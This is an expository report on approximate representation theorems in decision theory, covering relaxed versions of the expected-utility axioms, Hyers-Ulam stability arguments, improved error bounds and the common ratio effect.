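# Approximate rationality as a research programme in decision theory

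## What an approximate version of a theorem says

Decision theory is the formal study of how people choose, or ought to choose, especially when the outcomes are uncertain. Many of its central results show that if a person's choices obey certain rules, called axioms, that person chooses exactly as if maximising a particular kind of utility. Real people obey the axioms only roughly. The approximate rationality programme asks whether these results also hold approximately, that is, whether someone who almost obeys an axiom chooses almost like a person who maximises the corresponding utility, and how large the difference is.

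### The exact theorem

A preference is one person's ranking of a set of options, with ties allowed. Theorists usually require it to be complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). The options are often lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a known probability for each, such as $4,000 with probability 80% and nothing with probability 20%. A sure $3,000 is also a lottery, with probability 100% on one prize.

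A utility function assigns each option a number. It represents a preference if better options always get larger numbers and equally good ones get equal numbers. Expected utility is a special case in which the utility of a lottery is the sum of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.85 for $3,000 and 1 for $4,000. An 80% chance of $4,000 then has an expected utility of 0.8, so this person takes a sure $3,000 instead.

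Nobody can observe such numbers directly, so the theory needs a test that refers only to choices, and a representation theorem provides one. Such a theorem establishes that a preference satisfies axiom A (usually alongside some milder axioms) if and only if a utility function of form F represents it. The classic version for expected utility is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from the 1940s. The usual axioms, as in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023), are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. Together with completeness and transitivity, it guarantees some continuous utility function over lotteries, and independence forces that function into the expected-utility form. Independence requires that if lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, then mixing both with the same third lottery in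 the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, if you prefer p to q, you should also prefer a coin toss between p and a holiday to a coin toss between q and the same holiday.

Experiments have found violations of independence for decades, and the exact theorem is not much help in interpreting them. It implies that a person who violates the axiom does not maximise expected utility. That conclusion is the same for someone whose choices make no sense and for someone who would satisfy the axiom if one probability changed by two percentage points.

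### The approximate form

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon*, propose replacing axiom A with a relaxed axiom A(ε), which tolerates violations up to a stated size ε. An approximate representation theorem then has this form:

If a preference satisfies A(ε), there are utility functions u and v such that u represents the preference, v has the standard form F, and |u(x) − v(x)| ≤ δ for every option x. The bound δ shrinks as ε shrinks.

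The function u describes the actual person, and v describes a hypothetical person who satisfies the axiom exactly. The approximation guarantee δ bounds the uniform distance between the two functions, which is the largest gap between them over all options. If δ = 0 when ε = 0, the functions coincide and we recover one direction of the exact theorem, from axiom to utility. The converse may hold only with a different constant, or it may be unknown whether it holds. Chambers and Echenique leave it open for one of their results on lotteries.

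Proving such a theorem requires deciding what counts as a small violation. Chambers and Echenique's relaxed independence axiom allows the proportions of a mixture to shift by less than ε, so ε is a probability and an experimenter can look for it by varying the odds. In some of their other axioms, ε is an amount of money or a length of delay. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) studies someone who chooses on behalf of a group, and ε is an amount of utility. Whenever every member finds x at least as good as y, the decision maker may rate x below y, but by no more than ε. A tolerance in utility is convenient in a proof but harder to observe than one in odds or dollars, and Nascimento has to translate it into choices between mixtures to say what it means for behaviour.

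The distance also needs a definition. Uniform distance suits utilities because it covers every option, including those not yet offered. The choice is more delicate for probabilities, as an example from *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento 2022) shows. One distribution puts all its weight on the number 0, and another puts all its weight on 0.01. Total variation, which here adds up the absolute differences in probability at each point, puts them at distance 2, the maximum, and would do the same if the second distribution put all its weight on 1. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance accounts for how close the numbers are and gives 0.01. Closeness in total variation implies closeness in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, but not the reverse, so a theorem stated in total variation is stronger and may fail where the weaker version holds.

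Approximate theorems also differ in how fast δ grows with ε. In Nascimento's result on groups, δ is ε/2, whatever the size of the group. In Chambers and Echenique's bound under relaxed independence, δ is ε times the square of the number of prizes. With an ε of 0.01, δ is therefore 0.09 for three prizes and 1, the whole scale of utility, for ten. Both theorems justify the claim that a small violation means a nearby standard utility, but we need the rate to know whether "small" includes the violations that people actually commit.

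### Why the scale has to be fixed

A number such as δ = 0.1 has no meaning until someone fixes the units of utility. Multiplying u and v by 1,000 changes the gap to 100, and dividing them by 1,000 changes it to 0.0001, but neither affects any choice. Chambers and Echenique say their results would be "meaningless without some canonical normalization".

Giving the best prize utility 1 and the worst prize utility 0 determines v, because only the zero and unit of an expected utility function can be chosen freely, but it does not determine u. Suppose a person satisfies independence exactly, with expected utility v running from 0 to 1, and let u be the square of v. Squaring preserves the order of numbers between 0 and 1, so u represents the same preference and also runs from 0 to 1. Yet a lottery with v = 0.5 has u = 0.25, a gap of 0.25 even though the person never violates independence.

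So the normalisation has to fix u in the middle as well as at the ends. In their results on lotteries, Chambers and Echenique set u(p) equal to the probability α at which the person is indifferent between the lottery p and a gamble that pays the best prize with probability α and the worst prize otherwise. A gap of 0.1 in u then means a difference of ten percentage points in the chance of the best prize. Where the options are uncertain payments of money, they set u equal to the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good, so the gap is in dollars.

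Nascimento fixes the unit for measuring violations by picking two options that the decision maker strictly ranks and expressing ε as a fraction of the utility difference between them. The relaxed axiom has no content if ε is at least as large as the whole range of the decision maker's utility, because no pair of options can then violate it. A guarantee can be vacuous in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constant function ½ lies within ½ of every utility function, so if the standard family includes constant functions, a guarantee with δ = ½ holds for every decision maker.

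### From nearby utilities to nearly best choices

Closeness of two functions would be of limited interest if it had no consequences for choice. It has a simple one. Let x be an option that maximises v, and let y be any other available option. Then:

- u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ, because the functions differ by at most δ at x;
- v(x) − δ ≥ v(y) − δ, because x maximises v;
- v(y) − δ ≥ u(y) − 2δ, because the functions differ by at most δ at y.

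Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) − 2δ. Someone who chooses for this person by maximising the standard utility v gets within 2δ of the best result, as measured by the person's own utility u. If δ = 0.05 and utility is measured as the chance of winning the best prize, the loss is at most ten percentage points.

The factor of two cannot be improved without further assumptions. If u is 0.4 at x and 0.6 at y while v is 0.5 at both, then δ is 0.1, and an agent who maximises v may choose x, for a loss of 0.2. The bound limits the loss of utility but does not determine which option is chosen. A safe bond may maximise v while a risky share maximises u.

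The argument also works with u and v exchanged, so a person who maximises u exactly maximises v to within 2δ.

In economics, ε-maximisation means choosing an option whose utility is within a set margin of the best available. Chambers and Echenique trace the idea to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. Computer scientists use it freely when an exact optimum would take too long to find. Economists have tended to distrust it because the margin depends on a scale of utility that somebody has to choose. An approximate representation theorem ties both the scale and the margin to behaviour.

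An approximate version of a theorem also shows which predictions of the standard theory are safe. If v(x) exceeds v(y) by more than 2δ, the actual person must prefer x, because u(x) ≥ v(x) − δ > v(y) + δ ≥ u(y). If the difference is smaller than 2δ, the person may prefer either one. For example, if v gives one lottery 0.85 and another 0.8, we can predict that the person prefers the first when δ = 0.01, but not when δ = 0.05.

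### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics predates its use in decision theory. In 1940 Stanislaw Ulam gave a talk on unsolved problems to the mathematics club of the University of Wisconsin. One of his questions, reproduced in Jung's *On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation* (2013), concerns homomorphisms, functions that carry the product of two elements of a group to the product of their values. Ulam asked whether a function that does this with only a small error everywhere must be close to a true homomorphism. In a passage quoted in Rassias's *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings*, he also asked more generally when one can change the hypotheses of a theorem a little and still keep its conclusion, at least approximately.

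Donald Hyers gave a partial answer in 1941, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*. If f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than ε, then exactly one additive function a stays within ε of f, where additive means that a(x + y) always equals a(x) + a(y). Hyers proved this for functions between Banach spaces, a class that includes the ordinary number line. He also showed that a(x) is the limit of f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ as n grows. For example, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin x is not additive, but f(x + y) differs from f(x) + f(y) by at most 0.3. At 2ⁿx the sine term is still no larger than 0.1, so dividing by 2ⁿ shrinks it to zero in the limit. This leaves a(x) = x, which is never more than 0.1 from f. Chambers and Echenique's proofs rely heavily on results of this kind, called stability theorems, because many axioms about choice turn into equations that a utility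 function must satisfy.

The phrase "almost implies near" comes from Anderson's *“Almost” implies “near”* (1986), which constructs a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property, and proves that such an object lies near one that satisfies the property exactly. According to *Neoclosed Forcing* (Fajardo and Keisler 2004), the theorem covers a certain class of properties, and the objects must come from a compact set. Anderson's applications ranged from matrices that almost commute to competitive equilibria in economics. His general principle guarantees that some degree of approximation is close enough for any desired distance, but doesn't specify that degree, though he gave an example of how one might add that information.

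Chambers and Echenique applied the two traditions to the axioms of individual choice, proving theorems about known risks, unknown probabilities and delayed rewards. In their conclusion, they suggest that "one could arguably ask about approximate versions of most research in decision theory." They describe their own results as relatively simple, many of them translations of known stability theorems, and expect that other questions in the field can be handled the same way. They also want better constants, so that the guarantees can help in judging how serious an observed violation is.

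That is a conjecture about a field, supported by evidence from three domains and by some earlier work. Nascimento lists earlier results of a similar kind, including Elchanan Mossel's 2012 quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting and Ziv Hellman's 2013 work on how far a group's beliefs can depart from a common starting point. Franklin Fisher asked in 1969 how close a production function comes to one with a simpler structure. Chambers and Echenique add the suggestion that researchers should routinely ask this kind of question about representation theorems.

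### Measuring a misfit without a theorem

Economists had already proposed ways to score how far a consumer's purchases stray from consistency. Sydney Afriat, Hal Varian, and the pair Houtman and Maks each did so between 1973 and 1990. Houtman and Maks look for the largest consistent subsets of the purchases. If such a subset contains 48 of 50 purchases, the consumer looks nearly rational, but the count doesn't limit how much the consumer lost in the other two. Chambers and Echenique argue that this literature relies on intuition to get from a small score to a nearby theory, whereas an approximate theorem would supply a proof and a bound.

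*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2018), by Echenique, Imai and Saito, is a borderline case. For any positive number e, they prove a theorem characterising the datasets that can be explained by staying within distance e of expected utility, where the departure may be in beliefs, utility or perceived prices. But they start from the standard model, loosen its conditions for an optimum and ask which data satisfy them, rather than asking what a small violation of an axiom such as independence implies.

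Unlike a score for a dataset, which describes only the choices in that dataset, a relaxed axiom covers every lottery the person might face. A finite experiment can therefore show that ε is at least 0.02, say, but cannot by itself show that ε is no larger.

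## Expected utility when probabilities are known

Chambers and Echenique begin with the setting of von Neumann and Morgenstern, in which a person ranks all the lotteries over a fixed list of prizes. There are d + 1 prizes, which leaves d probabilities free to vary, since all of them have to sum to 1. The ranking must satisfy four axioms:

- *Continuous weak order.* The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.
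- *Extremality.* One of the sure prizes is at least as good as every lottery, and another is at least as bad as every lottery.
- *Monotonicity.* If two gambles can pay only the best prize or the worst, the person strictly prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.
- *ε-reduction of compound lotteries.* The value of a mixture of two lotteries differs by less than ε from the value that the two lotteries predict for it.

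The axiom of ε-reduction is new. It measures the value of a lottery by its equivalent chance. This is the probability p for which the person finds the lottery exactly as good as getting the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. The other axioms ensure that every lottery has exactly one equivalent chance.

Suppose the best prize is $4,000, the worst is nothing, and a sure $3,000 has an equivalent chance of 85%. Under expected utility, a coin toss between $3,000 and nothing must have an equivalent chance of 42.5%, halfway between 85% and 0. With ε = 0.05, the relaxed axiom accepts anything between 37.5% and 47.5%. In general, if p and q have equivalent chances α₀ and α₁, and the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q has equivalent chance α, then the axiom requires

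|α − (λα₀ + (1 − λ)α₁)| < ε.

A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. If ε were zero, the person could replace each prize with its equivalent gamble without changing the compound lottery's value, which is why this axiom can replace independence. The axiom is also fairly easy to test. An experimenter can offer a series of choices between a fixed lottery and a gamble whose chance of the best prize rises step by step. The point at which the person switches gives the equivalent chance to within one step.

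Theorem 1 in Chambers and Echenique establishes that if a preference satisfies the four axioms, there are functions u and ℓ, both running from 0 to 1, such that:

- u represents the preference;
- ℓ is an expected utility function;
- u and ℓ agree on every sure prize;
- |u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (k − 1)ε for every lottery p with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2.

The gap is therefore less than dε across all lotteries. For a lottery with two possible prizes, it is less than ε, however many other prizes are on the list. This is useful because many experiments use lotteries with only two or three prizes.

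### How the proof works

Let u(p) be the equivalent chance of p. This function represents the preference because a higher chance of the best prize is always better. Then take the values of u at the sure prizes and weight them by their probabilities:

ℓ(p) = p₁u(prize 1) + p₂u(prize 2) + … 

No other expected utility function takes the same values at the sure prizes, so u determines ℓ. We still need to bound the gap between u and ℓ.

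For a lottery with two possible prizes, ε-reduction gives the bound directly. Suppose a lottery p pays x with probability 50%, y with 30% and z with 20%. We can view it as a coin toss between x and a lottery q, which pays y with probability 60% and z with 40%. By ε-reduction, u(p) is within ε of ½u(x) + ½u(q), and u(q) is within ε of 0.6u(y) + 0.4u(z). The error in u(q) is halved because q has half the weight in p, so the total error is less than 1.5ε.

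Chambers and Echenique repeat this step for longer lists, separating out one prize at a time, but they round the weight on each later error up to 1, which gives 2ε instead of 1.5ε in the example. A lottery with k prizes takes k − 1 steps, which explains the factor in the theorem.

Conversely, suppose u represents a preference, ℓ is an expected utility function, and the two agree on sure prizes and differ by less than ε everywhere. Then the preference satisfies 4ε-reduction. Let p₀ be a lottery with equivalent chance α₀. Its equivalent gamble has the same u as p₀, and ℓ of that gamble is exactly α₀. Since u and ℓ differ by less than ε at both p₀ and the gamble, ℓ(p₀) is within 2ε of α₀. Likewise, for any lottery p₁ with equivalent chance α₁, ℓ(p₁) is within 2ε of α₁. Because ℓ is linear, ℓ of a mixture of p₀ and p₁ is within 2ε of the corresponding weighted average of α₀ and α₁. It is also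 within 2ε of the mixture's own equivalent chance, so that chance is within 4ε of the weighted average.

If u is the equivalent chance, as in the proof of the theorem, each of these comparisons adds an error of ε rather than 2ε, and the preference satisfies 2ε-reduction. In both cases, for a fixed number of prizes, almost satisfying the axiom is equivalent to being near expected utility, up to a constant factor. The condition in Theorem 1 is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, up to that factor, so a person with a large ε cannot have a utility function very close to the standard form.

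### A tighter bound

The rounding in the proof matters when there are many prizes. If we separate four equally likely prizes one at a time and keep the weights, the error is below ε + ¾ε + ½ε = 2.25ε, compared with the published bound of 3ε. Splitting them into two pairs first lowers the bound to 2ε, because the first split adds up to ε and splitting each pair adds up to ½ε. With eight equally likely prizes, three rounds of halving give a bound of 3ε, compared with 7ε in the theorem. Each doubling of the number of prizes adds one round, so this bound grows with the logarithm of their number.

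When the probabilities are unequal, an even split isn't always best. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem*, solve a problem that covers this case. They consider functions f whose value at a mixture exceeds the corresponding average by at most 1:

f(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λf(p) + (1 − λ)f(q) + 1.

Among all such functions that are zero at the corners of the domain (here, the sure prizes), Dilworth and colleagues find the largest, E. Its value at a lottery p is the smallest possible sum m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …, where the m's are non-negative whole numbers, one for each prize that p can pay, with 2^(−m₁) + 2^(−m₂) + … ≤ 1. We can read m₁ as the number of splits needed to isolate the first prize, so isolating likely prizes early keeps the sum small. For a lottery with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the best m's are 1, 2,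 3 and 3, and E is 1.05. E is also the average length of a Huffman code, which gives frequent symbols short codewords. They also prove that E lies between the lottery's entropy in bits (a standard measure of how spread out its probabilities are) and that entropy plus 1.

To apply this to Theorem 1, we use the difference u − ℓ, which is zero at every sure prize. Because the value of ℓ at a mixture is exactly the average of its values at the lotteries being mixed, ε-reduction limits how far u − ℓ at the mixture can differ from its own average over those lotteries. Both (u − ℓ)/ε and (ℓ − u)/ε therefore satisfy the conditions on f, and neither can exceed E, so |u(p) − ℓ(p)| ≤ εE(p). Since E is largest when all prizes are equally likely, the gap is at most 2ε for four prizes instead of 3ε, and about 3.55ε for eleven instead of 10ε.

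This application to preferences was calculated for this report and appears in neither paper. Dilworth and colleagues prove that their constant is the best possible for approximately convex functions, which have to satisfy the inequality in only one direction. Because the difference u − ℓ has to satisfy it in both directions, a smaller constant may be enough. Laczkovich's *The local stability of convexity, affinity and of the Jensen equation* (2000) leads to the same figures through an inequality between the constants for the one-sided and two-sided problems.

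Choosing u by equivalent chances improves the bound slightly. It makes u and ℓ agree on every gamble between the best and worst prizes, so we don't need to separate those two prizes and can count them as one. With three prizes in all, one split is then enough, and the gap is less than ε. The bound falls to 1.67ε for four prizes and to 3.4ε for eleven.

No proof can entirely remove the dependence on the number of prizes. Cabello Sánchez, Castillo and Papini (2005), in *Seven views on approximate convexity and the geometry of K-spaces*, report Laczkovich's finding that the best constant for the two-sided problem grows like the logarithm of the dimension on a simplex, the shape formed by all lotteries over a list of prizes. But they show that on cubes and balls, one constant works in every dimension.

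They also describe a function of Nigel Kalton's that we can turn into a preference satisfying all four axioms. Suppose there are eleven prizes, and each of the nine middling ones has an equivalent chance of ½. We calculate a lottery's bonus for variety from ten numbers: the probability of each middling prize, and the combined probability of the best and worst. We sort these from largest to smallest, multiply the i-th by log₂ i, and add the results. The bonus of a mixture of two lotteries is never below the average of their bonuses, and never more than 1 above it. The person's utility is expected utility plus c times the bonus, where ε is small and c is just below ε. When all ten numbers are 10%, the bonus is 2.18, so for eleven prizes the best constant on the scale of equivalent chances lies between 2.18 and 3.4.

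The bounds are less informative near certainty. Chambers and Echenique point out that u and ℓ agree at sure prizes, so by continuity they must also be close for lotteries that are almost sure. This is useful because people distort probabilities especially strongly there, but the axioms don't determine how fast the gap closes. The function E doesn't determine this either, because it is at least 1 for every lottery with more than one possible prize, even one that pays $4,000 with probability 99.9%.

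### Relaxing independence instead

Chambers and Echenique also directly relax the more familiar axiom, independence. Under ε-independence, if the person is indifferent between p and q, then for every proportion α and every third lottery r there is a proportion α′, less than ε away from α, such that the person is indifferent between αp + (1 − α)r and α′q + (1 − α′)r. Their Theorem 2 again gives a utility u and an expected utility ℓ that agree on sure prizes, but this time the gap between u and ℓ is less than (d + 1)²ε.

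The square comes from the proof, which replaces each of the K = d + 1 prizes in a lottery by its equivalent gamble. Each replacement can shift every weight by up to ε, so after K replacements each weight may be off by up to Kε. Adding these errors over the K prizes gives a total of up to K²ε.

We can avoid the square by using ε-independence on only two lotteries at a time. In a mixture λp + (1 − λ)q, replacing p by its equivalent gamble shifts the weight by less than ε, and replacing q by its equivalent gamble shifts it by less than ε again. This leaves a mixture of two gambles between the best and worst prizes, with a weight within 2ε of λ. Its chance of the best prize is therefore within 2ε of λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q). So ε-independence implies 2ε-reduction, and Theorem 1 then gives a gap below 2dε. Splitting the prizes lowers this bound further. The derivation needs monotonicity, which Chambers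 and Echenique use in their proof of Theorem 2 but leave out of its statement.

The table compares the bounds, as multiples of ε, for lotteries over the whole list of prizes. The columns with splitting were calculated for this report and leave out the small improvement for the best and worst prizes.

| Number of prizes | Theorem 1 | Theorem 1 with splitting | Theorem 2 | Theorem 2 through 2ε-reduction, with splitting |
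|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 9 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 16 | 4.00 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.55 | 121 | 7.09 |

For ten prizes and an ε of 0.01, the tighter argument lowers the bound in Theorem 2 from 1 to 0.068. Much of the guarantee's apparent weakness under relaxed independence therefore comes from the proof rather than from the behaviour the axiom allows.

Chambers and Echenique leave open whether Theorem 2 has a converse. A direct converse, in which closeness to expected utility implies ε-independence with some larger constant, fails. Suppose a person is indifferent between p and q, and let the third lottery r be q. Then α′q + (1 − α′)r equals q for every α′, so the axiom requires every mixture of p and q to be exactly as good as q, however much tolerance it allows in the weights. But a utility function can be extremely close to expected utility and still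 rank a coin toss between two equally good lotteries slightly below either of them. Such a preference violates ε-independence for every ε. Any converse would need a different relaxation, perhaps one that tolerates a small error in the value of the mixture, as ε-reduction does.

### The common ratio effect

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violations of independence in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), tested a simple version on 95 people. They offered a hypothetical choice between an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and a sure 3,000, about a month's income for a typical family at the time, and 80% took the sure amount. When they divided both chances by four, making the choice one between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000.

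Economists call this the common ratio effect. Each of the less likely gambles gives a one-quarter chance of getting one of the original options and a three-quarters chance of getting nothing. By independence, someone who prefers the sure 3,000 must also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

Chambers and Echenique, who use the same numbers in dollars, report majorities of 82% and 83% for these choices. Those percentages come from a different pair of problems in the same study, where 82% preferred a sure 2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. After Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. This pattern also violates independence, so the error doesn't affect the argument, though the majority in the second common ratio choice was considerably smaller than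 the 83% Chambers and Echenique report. McGranaghan and other economists have since argued that adding a small random disturbance to expected utility can account for many such findings.

To see how large an ε the effect might involve, we need a complete preference, and Chambers and Echenique take one from cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities. A chance p of winning x dollars, and otherwise nothing, is worth g(p) times x^0.54, where

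g(p) = p^0.74 / (p^0.74 + (1 − p)^0.74)^(1/0.74).

The parameters come from estimates by George Wu and Richard Gonzalez. The next table gives the values for the four options, on a scale where $4,000 is worth 1, and the expected utilities calculated from the same values for the sure prizes.

| Option | Prospect theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 with probability 80% | 0.700 | 0.800 |
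| $3,000 for sure | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| $4,000 with probability 20% | 0.251 | 0.200 |
| $3,000 with probability 25% | 0.249 | 0.214 |

The model narrowly reproduces the effect, because the last two options are nearly tied at 0.251 and 0.249. Chambers and Echenique raise the chance of $3,000 from 25% to 27%, which increases that option's value to 0.262 and reverses the preference. They conclude that adjusting a mixture weight by 0.02 reconciles these choices with an approximate version of independence. Raising the chance to only 25.3% would also be enough.

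They note that the adjustment applies only to these four lotteries, not to the model as a whole. They also plot the difference between g(p), the model's value for a chance p of the best prize, and p, the expected utility of the same gamble. The difference reaches about 0.1 at a probability of around 83%, where g is 0.73. It grows quickly as p falls below 1, and is already 0.03 at 99%.

These are two-prize lotteries, for which Theorem 1 guarantees a gap below ε. If we use the prospect-theory value as u, the guarantee can hold only if ε is more than about 0.1. The proof uses equivalent chances instead. On that scale, a chance p of the best prize always has u = p, so the gap in the plot disappears, but the distortion shows up in gambles on other prizes. In the model, a sure $1,667 is as good as a 71% chance of $4,000. Exact reduction would therefore give a 71% chance of $1,667 an equivalent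 chance of 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, but the model gives it 38%. If $1,667 is among the prizes, ε must therefore be at least 0.12 for this preference to satisfy the relaxed axiom. Lotteries that nobody has checked could require a larger ε.

Relaxed independence does worse. The model values a sure $3,000 and a 93.7% chance of $4,000 equally, at 0.856, but it values a coin toss between them at about 0.843. ε-independence requires exact indifference between the coin toss and either option, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to this preference however large we make ε, even though a shift of 0.02 seemed to repair independence.

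An error of 0.1 is also large compared with the utility differences that decide these choices. The expected utility function in the table correctly predicts that the person takes the sure $3,000, but it predicts the wrong choice between the smaller chances, by a margin of 0.014. When u and ℓ can differ by 0.1, only a margin above 0.2 guarantees a correct prediction, and both margins in the common ratio problem are far smaller.

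An adjustment of 0.02 is enough to reverse one preference between two nearly equal options, but ε in the axiom is much larger, at 0.12, because it must cover the largest error over all mixtures. Even for the 25% chance of $3,000, reduction predicts an equivalent chance of 23.4% and the model gives 19.8%, an error of almost 0.04.

We can infer even less from a person's choices alone. If someone takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, we learn only that their equivalent chance of $4,000 for the sure amount is above 80%. If they then prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, we learn only that their equivalent chance for the 25% gamble is below 20%. The two equivalent chances could be 80.1% and 19.9%, which would put the person's error, ε, at about 0.001. The prospect-theory model predicts the same choices, but its ε is at least 0.12.

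To narrow this range, an experimenter has to find the points at which people are indifferent, instead of recording which option they choose, and has to test lotteries other than the ones that made the effect famous. In this model, the error for a 71% chance of a middling prize is about three times as large as in the common ratio problem.

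## Unknown probabilities and delayed rewards

A lottery over a fixed list of prizes has a limited number of parts, so we could bound the error by splitting the lottery into them. Sums of money and lengths of delay can grow without limit. For most of their results about these quantities, Chambers and Echenique use the argument behind Hyers's 1941 theorem, which requires that there be no upper limit.

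### The doubling argument

Suppose f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than ε. Setting y = x puts f(2x) within ε of 2f(x), so f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). If we repeat the step with 2x in place of x and divide by 2 again, f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2. The sequence

f(x), f(2x)/2, f(4x)/4, f(8x)/8, …

therefore moves by at most ε/2, then ε/4, then ε/8. These steps add up to no more than ε, so the sequence converges to a limit a(x) within ε of f(x).

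The limit is exactly additive because the original inequality also holds for 2ⁿx and 2ⁿy, and dividing it by 2ⁿ leaves an error of at most ε/2ⁿ, which vanishes as n grows. It is also the only additive function within ε of f. Two such functions can differ by at most 2ε at any point, but if they differed by d > 0 at x, they would differ by kd at kx, which exceeds 2ε for large enough k.

Because the argument only moves upward from x, it doesn't need negative numbers. As *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it* (2010) points out, Hyers's theorem holds on any semigroup, including the non-negative numbers and the whole-number dates 0, 1, 2, .... Every additive function on the whole numbers is a straight line through zero. There are wild exceptions on the real numbers, but a mild condition such as monotonicity excludes them.

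The permitted error can also grow with x and y. In Rassias's extension, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes, it may be as large as c(|x|^p + |y|^p) for some power p below 1. Each doubling of x multiplies this error by 2^p, and dividing by 2 more than makes up for it. Brzdęk (2014), in *On Ulam's Type Stability of the Cauchy Additive Equation*, gives the resulting bound, which for p between 0 and 1 is

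|f(x) − a(x)| ≤ c|x|^p / (1 − 2^(p−1)),

and reports that nobody can improve it in general. For c = 1 and p = ½, the gap is at most 3.41√x. That is 341 when x is 10,000 and 3,414 when x is a million, so the gap grows in absolute terms but falls from 3.4% of x to 0.34%.

The bound grows without limit as p approaches 1, and the theorem is false at p = 1. According to *Conditional stability of the homomorphism equation*, Gajda showed this failure in 1991 and also proved a version for p above 1 by repeatedly halving x instead of doubling it. Rassias and Šemrl (1992) constructed a counterexample in *On the behavior of mappings which do not satisfy Hyers-Ulam stability*. In 1994, Găvruta replaced the powers with a general error function φ(x, y). Chambers and Echenique's theorem on unknown probabilities has this general form.

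### Bets on unknown probabilities

Economists use the term ambiguity for situations in which a person has to choose without knowing the probabilities. Chambers and Echenique use a simplified version of a model by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. It has d possible states of the world, and an act is a list of non-negative payments, one for each state. An act might pay $100 if a new drug works and nothing if it doesn't. The person is neutral towards known risks, so a known 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to them.

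The utility u(x) is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the act x. A half-and-half mixture of two acts pays the average of their payments in every state. Under exact independence, the mixture is worth the average of what the two acts are worth. The relaxed axiom, φ-approximate independence, allows an error in dollars that can depend on the acts:

|u(½x + ½y) − ½u(x) − ½u(y)| ≤ φ(x, y).

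Theorem 3 concerns a continuous preference for which more money is better. It requires a single number Θ such that, for all acts x and y,

φ(x, y) + ½φ(2x, 2y) + ¼φ(4x, 4y) + … ≤ Θ.

Then there is a linear function v(x) = p₁x₁ + … + p_d x_d that never differs from u by more than Θ. The p's are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can read them as the person's subjective probabilities and v as subjective expected utility. The proof constructs p₁ as the limit of the value per dollar of a bet on state 1 as the bet grows.

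To prove the theorem, we mix the act 2x with an act that pays nothing, which gives x. By the relaxed axiom, u(x) is within φ(2x, 0) of u(2x)/2. Doubling again adds at most ½φ(4x, 0) to the error, and so on, as in Hyers's argument. The limit of u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ is v(x).

The weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2, so if violations never exceed a fixed ε, the gap between u and v is at most 2ε (Corollary 4). The factor of 2 is the best possible, as an example with two states shows. If someone values an act at its average payment minus a charge of 10(1 − e^(−0.05m)) dollars, where m is the amount by which the first state pays more than the second (and zero if it pays less), the charge approaches $10 as m grows. The gap between this valuation and the only linear function that stays close to it therefore also approaches $10, but no violation of independence reaches $5. Conversely, if u is within δ of a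 linear function, no violation can exceed 2δ.

Chambers and Echenique describe Theorem 3 as covering violations that grow more slowly than the amounts of money involved, but their hypothesis is stricter. Its first term is φ(x, y) itself, so if a single Θ applies to all acts, no violation can exceed Θ. To allow slow growth, Θ must depend on x and y. The proof still works with this change, but the guarantee becomes looser in dollars as the payments grow, as in Rassias's extension.

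High stakes determine whether any linear approximation exists. The sure equivalent of an act lies between its smallest and largest payments, so two acts that pay at most $100 cannot produce a violation larger than $100. A preference can therefore lack a linear approximation only if its violations keep growing with the payments. The size of the guarantee also depends on small stakes, because a large violation there widens the gap.

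### Preferences that scaling leaves unchanged

The second part of Theorem 3 establishes that u and v are equal when preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying every payment by the same positive number never changes a ranking. Chambers and Echenique note that this equality holds however large Θ is, so a relaxed axiom gives an exact result.

If a preference is homothetic, then u(10x) = 10u(x), so multiplying the payments by ten also multiplies any violation of independence by ten. Multiplying the payments by a million turns a one-cent violation into $10,000, and a large enough multiplier makes it exceed any Θ. A homothetic preference therefore meets the hypothesis only if it has no violations.

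Maxmin expected utility, a model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is the best-known homothetic preference that violates independence. A person with this preference considers several priors (assignments of probabilities to the states) and values each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Suppose there are two states and the probability of the first could be anything from 40% to 60%. A bet of $100 on either state is then worth $40, but a half-and-half mixture of the two bets pays $50 for sure, so the violation is $10. With bets of $200 the violation is $20, but its weight in the sum is half as large, so this term also adds $10. Every later term adds $10 too, which makes the sum infinite. This is the case p = 1, where the stability theorem fails.

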